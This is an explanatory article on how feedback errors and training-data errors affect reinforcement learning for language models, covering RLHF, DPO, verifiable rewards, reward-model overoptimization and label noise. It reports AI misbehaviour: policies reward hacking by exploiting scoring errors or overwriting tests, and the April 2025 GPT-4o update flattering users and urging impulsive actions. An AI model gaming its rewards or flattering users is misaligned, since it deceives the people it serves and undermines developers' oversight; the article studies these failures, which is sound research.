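# Feedback quality and training data quality in reinforcement learning for language models

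## What counts as feedback and what counts as training data

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and RL changes which of its possible answers it tends to give. Developers prompt the model, score each answer, and adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The model being trained is called the policy, and each answer it samples for a prompt during training is called a rollout.

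Every part of this process can contain mistakes. People who compare two answers sometimes pick the worse one. A checking program may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". A prompt may have no answer, or be so easy that the model learns nothing from it, and an example answer may be wrong. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose which faults to fix, and researchers disagree about whether errors in feedback do as much harm as errors in training data. Some of the disagreement is about terminology, since a wrong entry in an answer key counts as bad data in one paper and bad feedback in another. The two standard pipelines show how feedback and training data each affect the model.

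### Learning from human preferences

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, each with its own dataset.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Nobody judged the model's own answers at this step. If an example contains a mistake, the model learns to reproduce it.

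Next came the preference labels. For each of 33,000 prompts the labelers saw between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers breaks down into 36 pairs, each with a label that records which answer was better, so a labeler who puts the best of nine answers last gets eight of the 36 pairs wrong at a stroke. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model whose final layer outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

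$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler chose, y_l is the answer the labeler rejected, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted chance that a labeler picks an answer is 50 percent when both answers have the same score and 88 percent when that answer scores 2 points higher. The loss is small when the chosen answer has the higher score and large when it has the lower one. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

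A wrong label enters this loss with its sign reversed, and it can have a large effect. Each pair updates the reward model in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives to the choice opposite the label. If the better answer leads by 2 points, a correct label has a weight of 0.12, while a flipped label has a weight of 0.88 in the other direction, about seven times as much. If about 12 percent of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the two effects balance at that lead of 2, and the better answer still scores higher, though by less than it would with clean labels.

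In the last step the policy answered 31,000 further prompts, which carried no human labels at all, and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) did the updating. It compares each score with a prediction from a second network, the value model, makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable, and limits how far a single update can go. What the procedure maximizes is the expected score minus a penalty:

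$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model, usually the SFT model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty exists because the reward model can be wrong. Ouyang's team added it to reduce over-optimization, in which the policy raises its score in ways that no labeler would reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and keeps the answers varied.

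This objective has an exact solution, which puts the two kinds of input side by side:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The example answers from SFT shape the left factor, and the labels shape the right factor through the reward model. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. When the reward model overrates an answer, the answer's odds grow exponentially with the size of the error. With β at 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.2 points multiplies its odds against a correctly scored answer by 7.4. Real training moves toward this optimum but stops short of it.

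Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to remove the separate reward model. Rearranged, it expresses the score of an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. They put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward model's score. The resulting method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on stored pairs, without fresh rollouts. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy currently orders the two wrongly. A flipped label therefore affects the policy directly, whereas in the PPO version it affects the policy through a reward model fitted to thousands of other labels as well.

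### Learning from verifiable rewards

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check an answer without asking anyone which answer they prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective the same way, with a reward of either 0 or 1 and the same KL penalty.

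The loop begins with a prompt that has a reference answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or a suite of tests for a program. The policy samples a group of rollouts. A verifier compares the final answer in each with the reference, or runs the program against the tests, and returns the reward. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it asked for the final answer inside a box so that a rule could find it, and added an equally weighted reward for correct formatting. It avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where a policy gains reward through errors in the feedback instead of by doing the task.

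*Tulu 3* used PPO for its updates. The more common choice since then is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, at first with a learned reward model and 64 rollouts per question. GRPO drops the value model and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

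G is the number of rollouts in the group, r_i is the reward of rollout i, and A_i is its advantage. In the basic version, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, A_i. A positive advantage makes the tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less probable, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero.

In one example, the prompt is to find the probability that two fair coins show the same face, and the four rollouts in the group end in 1/2, 0.5, 1/4 and 3/4. The first two are correct, so a sound verifier with the correct reference returns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation of these rewards are both 0.5, so a correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and an incorrect one has an advantage of −1. The table also shows two faulty versions of the same check. In both, one reward is 1 and three are 0, which gives a mean of 0.25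 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

| Final answer | Reference 1/2, sound verifier | Reference 1/2, verifier compares characters only | Wrong reference 1/4, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | reward 1, advantage +1.00 | reward 1, advantage +1.73 | reward 0, advantage −0.58 |
| 0.5 | reward 1, advantage +1.00 | reward 0, advantage −0.58 | reward 0, advantage −0.58 |
| 1/4 | reward 0, advantage −1.00 | reward 0, advantage −0.58 | reward 1, advantage +1.73 |
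| 3/4 | reward 0, advantage −1.00 | reward 0, advantage −0.58 | reward 0, advantage −0.58 |

The policy still learns something true with the character-matching verifier, but it also learns to avoid decimals. With the wrong reference, it learns to give the wrong answer. If the wrong reference had been 2/3, no rollout would have matched it, so all four rewards would have been 0 and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

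Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that all the rollouts in a group often get the same reward even when the verifier is right. If the policy always or never solves a problem, the problem yields no update apart from the KL penalty. This is largely why prompt quality matters in RLVR. Prompt quality also determines how much damage a scoring error can do. If one rollout in a group of G gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is the square root of G − 1, or 7.9 in a group of 64. So on a prompt that the policy cannot solve, one false positive (a bad answer that the verifier accepts) pushes the policy strongly toward a wrong answer, when the group would otherwise have had no effect.

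Large training runs combine the two pipelines. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used only rule-based rewards in one RL stage and added a learned preference reward for helpfulness and safety in a later one. Developers can also use automatic checks to build preference pairs, with a correct answer as the chosen response and an incorrect answer as the rejected one.

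### Where an error in each ingredient enters the update

*DeepSeekMath* describes all these methods in the same way. Each update is a sum over answers, where each answer contributes the parameter change that would make it more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. The data source determines which prompts and answers are in the sum, while the reward function and the algorithm determine the sign and size of each coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, so every example has equal weight. In RL it depends on the score, which *DeepSeekMath* notes that existing methods treat as fully reliable.

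| Ingredient | Where an error enters | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | They determine which rollouts the policy produces. A prompt that is too easy, too hard or off the subject yields no update or practice at the wrong task. | Training data |
| SFT examples | The model imitates the error. The error then persists in the starting policy and in the reference model of the KL penalty. | Training data |
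| Stored answers in preference pairs | For a reward model, they set the range of answers on which its scores are reliable. In DPO, they are the very texts whose probability moves. | Training data |
| Preference labels | A wrong label reverses the direction of its pair, in the reward model or, with DPO, in the policy. | Feedback |
| Reward model | A wrong score gives a rollout the wrong coefficient. | Feedback |
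| Verifier | A wrong verdict does the same, and also shifts the advantages of the other rollouts in the group. | Feedback |
| Reference answers | The verifier makes a correct comparison with a wrong target, for every rollout on that prompt. | Separate |

The ingredients also affect one another. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from the SFT model, so it started with whatever the SFT model had learned from the example answers. In RLVR, Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter the loop. The reference may be wrong or incomplete, the extraction of the final answer may fail, or the verifier may be faulty, whether it is a rule, a test suite or a language model. The policy may also have enough access to its environment to alter the verifier, for instance by overwriting the tests.

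A 10 percent error rate has different effects in preference labels, reference answers and verifiers. Wrong preference labels pass through a reward model, which averages them with the correct labels on similar pairs. A wrong reference answer distorts the rewards for the whole group of responses sampled for its prompt, but not the rewards for other prompts. A verifier that misgrades answers in one notation does so on every prompt, and the policy can learn to change its notation in response. Equal percentages of "noisy feedback" and "noisy data" therefore do not necessarily cause equal harm.

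### Two places where the line blurs

A preference dataset is training data in the everyday sense, since developers buy, store and download it. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, describe it as typically containing prompts, responses and rankings. The responses are material for learning, while the ranking is a judgement about them, and either can be bad when the other is good. A pair may contain two excellent answers with a label that marks the slightly worse one as better, or two bad answers with a correct label. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative shown, and that models can still learn from a well-labeled pair in which both answers are incorrect.

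Ivison and colleagues compared the effects of preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for policy training, and found that better preference data brought the largest gains. This finding could be evidence for the importance of either training data or feedback, because switching from one preference dataset to another changes both the answers and the labels.

Reference answers are harder to classify. They sit in the dataset next to the prompts, and someone had to write or collect them, but in RLVR the policy never reads them. In the GRPO formula, the reference answer appears only inside the reward. Zhu and Kang (2026) make this role explicit in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, where an accurate reward requires both a correct annotation and a reliable verifier, either of which can fail. If a wrong solution is used as an SFT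 example, the model learns to write it, whereas the same solution used as a reference answer affects the model only through the reward, which goes to rollouts that happen to arrive at it.

The literature has not settled on a name for wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang call them noisy data, and conclude from their experiments that high-quality data remains essential. Gupta and Joshi count them among the sources of verifier error. Zhu and Kang also give a practical reason to separate data faults from verifier faults. They regard verifier faults as often fixable engineering problems, but wrong annotations at scale as a lasting bottleneck. A developer can correct a verifier rule for every prompt at once, while correcting a reference requires somebody to solve the problem again. Some faults fit either category. If a problem has several valid answers and the key lists only one, a developer can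 extend the key or write a more tolerant verifier, and the policy will receive the same rewards either way.

From here on, *feedback* means whatever judges an answer: preference labels, reward models, verifiers, and the scores and verdicts they produce. *Training data* means prompts and example answers, including the stored answers in preference pairs. *Reference answers* belong to neither class and are always called reference answers. Rollouts also belong to neither, because the policy produces them from the prompts and nobody collects them in advance.

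Researchers who put feedback first argue that the policy becomes whatever the signal rewards, so errors in judging answers do more harm than comparable flaws in the prompts or examples. Those who put data first reply that RL mostly brings out abilities a model already has, so the prompts and example answers limit what any signal can achieve. A more recent position, which Gupta and Joshi survey most broadly, is that neither matters more in general because the harm depends on the kind of error. On this view, random mistakes in the reward mostly slow learning, while mistakes the policy can learn to exploit may ruin it.

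## The view that feedback quality comes first

The case for putting feedback first starts from the fact that, in on-policy RL, the policy generates all the training answers itself. Flawed SFT examples still do harm because they shaped the starting policy, but RL adds no new ones.

The prompts determine which answers are scored, but only the reward separates good answers from bad ones, and nothing later in the training loop corrects a wrong reward. An accurate reward can train away an unwanted behavior left over from supervised fine-tuning, as long as some rollouts don't show it.

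Training also makes otherwise rare scoring errors more common. A score consists of an answer's true quality plus some error, so the highest-scoring of many answers is likely to be both better than average and overrated. The more answers the policy tries, the more overrated the answers it can find. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that policy optimization "does not suppress but rather amplifies these errors".

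An error in the reward can therefore spread during training, while an error in the data stays the same size. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers contains flattery, that the reward model gives flattery an undeserved extra point, and that all answers are otherwise equal. With β at 0.1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 22,000, and 96 percent of the optimal policy's answers contain flattery. If flattery gets only half an extra point, the share is 13 percent. If one SFT example in 1,000 contained flattery instead, a model that imitated the examples perfectly would flatter once in 1,000 answers, however long the training lasted. The contrast holds only for reward errors that depend on something the policy can change about its answers. An error that affects all answers equally does not push the policy toward any particular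 kind of answer.

The argument starts with a faulty scorer overrating fresh answers, which doesn't happen in DPO because it trains on stored pairs. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported over-optimization in DPO and related methods. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model, as earlier work had found in RLHF. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. One likely reason for the over-optimization is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers in each pair, so it doesn't determine what happens to the probability of answers outside the dataset.

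### Overoptimization of a reward model

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 family. Measuring over-optimization takes many judgements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive, so the researchers replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated the scores of this "gold model" as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always in favor of the answer it scored higher, so by construction the labels contained no mistakes. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimized against each proxy, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

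They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

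$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how much true quality the policy gains at first, and β measures how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

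Larger proxies had a smaller β, and in the RL runs α was about the same for every proxy size, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more labels meant higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Using four times as many labels improved results substantially, while making four passes over the same labels was no better than making one. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy didn't make over-optimization worse, though it gained less from optimization.

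In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty, which Ouyang and colleagues had added to guard against over-optimization, acted only as a form of early stopping. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Because no label was wrong, the decline must have come from the way the proxies generalized. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers are better throughout the labeled pairs, a proxy may score length itself. The policy can then produce answers far longer than any in those pairs, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Their remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current answers. They calculated that doing this at k equal steps would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed constant, but they didn't test it.

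Gao and colleagues never found a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model training as a choice among answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution, and show that the gain in true reward has an upper limit of roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of labeled comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms, K or log(pM), sets the limit. Optimizing further than the labels support brings no more true reward and risks over-optimization. Each doubling of the labels raises the supportable divergence by only 0.7, so additional labels postpone the problem slowly.

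Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with current open models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. They picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers, or reweighted those answers as an ideal KL-regularized policy would, but did not train a policy.

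### A clean and a noisy reward model compared

The gold-and-proxy experiments show what happens when a reward model generalizes badly from perfect labels. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tested the effect of wrong labels directly. They trained one 3-billion-parameter proxy reward model on unaltered preference labels and another on the same labels with 30 percent flipped at random. They then ran PPO against each and scored the resulting answers with a separate open reward model that stood in for a human expert.

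On prompts about helpfulness, the policy trained with the clean reward model reached a win rate of 74.3 percent, compared with 48.7 percent for the policy trained with the noisy one. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4 determines win rates by comparing a policy's answers with the example answers from SFT. If the same is true here, the policy trained with the noisy reward model did no better than the examples. The noisy run's expert score also fell late in training, while the clean run kept improving, and the noisy run ended up further from the reference model. This fits the feedback-first argument, since the damage grew as optimization continued. Stopping the noisy run earlier would presumably have avoided some of the damage.

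A second experiment in the same paper tested the effect of removing doubtful labels from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers ranked the pairs by how badly a reward model fitted them over several passes, then trained a new reward model on only the best-fitting half. On helpfulness, the resulting policy won 40.7 percent of comparisons and lost 21.6 percent. A policy trained with a reward model built on the full dataset won 32.0 percent and lost 25.0 percent. On harmlessness, the win rate was 64.3 percent with the best-fitting half and 40.3 percent with the full dataset.

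Some of the worst-fitting pairs have labels that most readers would reverse. In one, the chosen answer to a question about stealing a neighbor's jewelry explains how to break in, and the rejected answer declines to help. But dropping a pair removes its prompt and both answers along with the label, so some of the improvement may come from better training data. The random flips don't have this problem, because they changed only the labels.

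The two comparisons show that poor feedback can do substantial harm, but not that it does more harm than poor data, because neither included a run with damaged prompts or SFT examples.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most prominent case outside the laboratory was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

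The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

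OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model generally did well on standard test sets, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results were good. The trial was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because evaluating a model with the signal used to train it can hide the errors it has learned. The trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well.

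The case has limits as evidence. OpenAI described its account as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company didn't publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from it. Still, the case shows how an added signal can shift the behavior of a widely used product in a direction its developer had explicitly ruled out. This could happen even if no individual rating was mistaken, because users who pressed thumbs-up may well have liked the answer, but OpenAI wanted the reward to measure something else.

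OpenAI dealt with the problem by withdrawing the model. Other researchers have looked for ways to train on a flawed signal without teaching the model the flaw. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog discusses inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training prompts explicitly asking for the unwanted behavior. They hope the model will associate the behavior with the instruction and drop it when the instruction is removed. The post credits Azarbal and colleagues (2025) with showing that using the method during RL can reduce reward hacking, and Tan and colleagues (2025) with showing that it can prevent emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow fault leads to misbehavior in unrelated situations. It also reports that effective instructions are hard to pick in advance and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. The method compensates for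 an error in the feedback by changing the prompts, which are training data.

### Whether ordinary label noise is costly

A critic can accept all of these findings and still doubt that everyday labeling mistakes matter much. The thumbs signal was consistently biased toward agreeable answers, while Gao and colleagues used perfect labels and optimized the policy very heavily. Neither case involved scattered mistakes with no consistent direction, which is what most people mean by noisy labels.

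Gao and colleagues themselves supply part of this reply. Suppose that a proxy score s is the true reward X plus an independent error Z with a mean of zero, and that both follow normal distributions. The expected true reward of an answer with score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

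If the error varies as much as the true reward does, half of every apparent gain is real. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true reward. Noise of this kind makes training less efficient but can't make the policy worse. Gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they concluded that the drop had another cause, most likely answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

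Random mistakes in preference labels have a similar effect. If a fraction e of labels is flipped regardless of content, an answer that labelers would choose with probability p is recorded as chosen with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. At a flip rate of 30 percent, a preference of 88 percent falls to 65 percent. This is still above one half, so a reward model trained on enough labels would rank the two answers correctly.

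This protection disappears when the errors cluster. Pan and colleagues show that the expected training loss on any example is an average of the loss on the correct label and the loss on wrong ones, weighted by the chance of an error on that example. Where wrong labels outnumber correct ones, the reward model learns the wrong preference. An overall error rate of 10 percent may therefore do little harm when the mistakes are spread evenly, but a good deal when they all concern the same kind of answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when raters share errors because they work under the same conditions, a reward model will learn the resulting bias, and larger datasets won't reliably remove it. The paper's support comes largely from research on other kinds of supervised learning, where networks often tolerate a large share of random label errors.

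In most experiments with reward models, random errors do moderate harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the training labels with arbitrary ones. The reward model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench and 0.629 on RM-Bench, two tests of whether a reward model prefers the better answer, compared with 0.532 and 0.452 when all the labels were arbitrary. An arbitrary label is often right by chance, so this is milder than flipping half the labels. In the same experiments, systematic errors in how strongly raters expressed their preferences made almost no difference, so systematic errors aren't always damaging.

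Aouad and colleagues also repeated their tests with noisy labels, 33.6 percent of which differed from the gold model's labels. Peak reward still grew with the number of labels along a similar curve, though the fit was looser. But their noise followed the Bradley–Terry model, so most of the wrong labels fell on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is harder for the critic to explain, because their flips were random and the policy still suffered badly. Part of the explanation is that random flips reliably preserve the order of two answers only when there are enough labels to average over, and a reward model trained on fewer can memorize individual mistakes. The labels were also noisier than the 30 percent flip rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 to 30 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, the dataset for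 their RLHF runs, were already unreliable. If 25 percent were wrong, flipping 30 percent at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 40 percent and cut the lead of correct labels over wrong ones from 50 percentage points to 20. In the same paper, lighter noise did much less damage to DPO. Flipping 20 percent of the labels lowered its win rate from 86.0 to 83.5 percent on helpfulness and from 71.0 to 69.5 percent on harmlessness.

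## The view that training data comes first

People who put training data first argue that RL mainly gets a language model to use abilities it already has. In their view, the starting model limits how well the trained model can perform, and the example answers and prompts determine how close training comes to that limit. They argue that the feedback only has to favor better answers on average, which fits the finding that scattered label errors usually do moderate harm.

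### What the starting model already contains

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out the early form of this view in *LIMA* and called its central claim the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the initial stage of text prediction, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a few good examples should be enough for the later training. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no RL and no preference labels. On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged answers from the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as those from DaVinci003, an RLHF-trained OpenAI model, in 65 percent of comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

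These comparisons mostly measured conversation. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested models on tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy kept rising over thousands of examples as reasoning improved, although formatting improved little after the first 100. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When trained instead on 1,000 examples of that kind of problem, it solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to GSM8K problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4 percent of the time. Preference comparisons can evidently miss large differences in skill, which weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis. The GSM8K result still supports choosing examples carefully, since both models trained on the same number.

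A newer version of the hypothesis measures how much information a model needs to do a task well. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using the model. Nobody can compute that minimum, so they built short programs and reported their lengths as upper bounds. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks. Models that had only been pretrained could reach similar scores, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes, so post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach. The measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it, so even a small adjustment could still require a great deal of accurate feedback.

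Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extended the argument to RLVR. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it within k attempts, so pass@k with a large k includes problems the model rarely solves. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them as k grew. With 128 attempts at the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its RL-trained version.

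A made-up case with two problems shows how both results can hold. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 20 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 11 to 45 percent, while pass@128 falls from 96 to 50 percent. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the real results. When Yue's team read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

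Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's answers, added new ways of reasoning. This is good evidence for the data-first view, because the example answers supplied something that RL on the model's own rollouts had not. But with every RL algorithm they tried, the trained model's accuracy in one attempt stayed far below the supposed limit, the base model's pass@256, so something other than the base model's abilities was limiting performance. Better feedback might have helped, although the rewards came from fairly reliable automatic checks, so the algorithms may have been the main problem.

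*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that RL can exceed this limit when it uses a curriculum, meaning a planned progression of prompts. If the claim holds up, the starting model matters less than Yue's team thought and the prompts matter more.

### The quality of stored answers

DPO learns directly from stored answers, so their quality should matter more there than in the PPO pipeline. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions:

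$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here π_w is the frequency of an answer among the chosen answers, and π_l is its frequency among the rejected ones. Training favors answers that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_w, so the policy reproduces the chosen answers and cannot improve on them. Rejected answers matter less, because two very different sets of them can give similar ratios wherever the chosen answers are common.

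The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already been through SFT. A 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the ranking to build pairs of chosen and rejected answers. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset, they first kept the worst answer as the rejected one and changed the chosen answer from the second-worst to the best. The score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of general conversation, rose from 25.8 to 36.5. They then kept the best answer as the chosen one and changed the rejected answer from the worst to the second-best. The score fell only from 36.5 to 33.6.

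Another comparison separated the quality of the chosen answers from the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. Improving the chosen answers with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, and widening the gap with the same chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4. The researchers also tried a version of DPO that used new samples from the policy as the rejected answers. It scored 37.6, close to the 35.8 from plain SFT on the chosen answers. Gains on mathematics were much smaller throughout, so the result applies most clearly to conversation.

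Every label in these pairs agreed with the reward model's ranking, so the experiments did not test wrong labels. In DPO, a wrong label also makes the chosen answers worse, because it puts the inferior answer in the chosen position. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the study's numbers. In its best dataset for the lead comparison, the chosen answers averaged −2.98 on the reward model's scale, with a lead of 3.54 over the rejected ones, and the trained policy scored 33.0. Flipping 30 percent of the labels would lower the chosen average to −4.04 and the lead to 1.42. Two other datasets had leads of about that size, with chosen averages of −3.56 and −6.59, and their policies scored 28.4 and 21.3. Interpolating between them gives a score of about 27 for the flipped dataset. That is a loss of 6 points, nearly as large as the loss from worse chosen answers. Averages may not predict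 a real run well, and the researchers didn't train on flipped labels, but their results do not show that answers matter more than labels.

The effect of poor stored answers also depends on the training method. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO-based RLHF on a policy of only 160 million parameters, small even for the time. They used a gold reward model to judge the answers in both of their datasets. For the high-quality dataset, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt and paired the best with another chosen at random. In the mixed dataset, half the pairs came from only two samples each, so the preferred answers were weaker on average. DPO did worse on the mixed dataset than on the high-quality one, while RLHF did about equally well on both.

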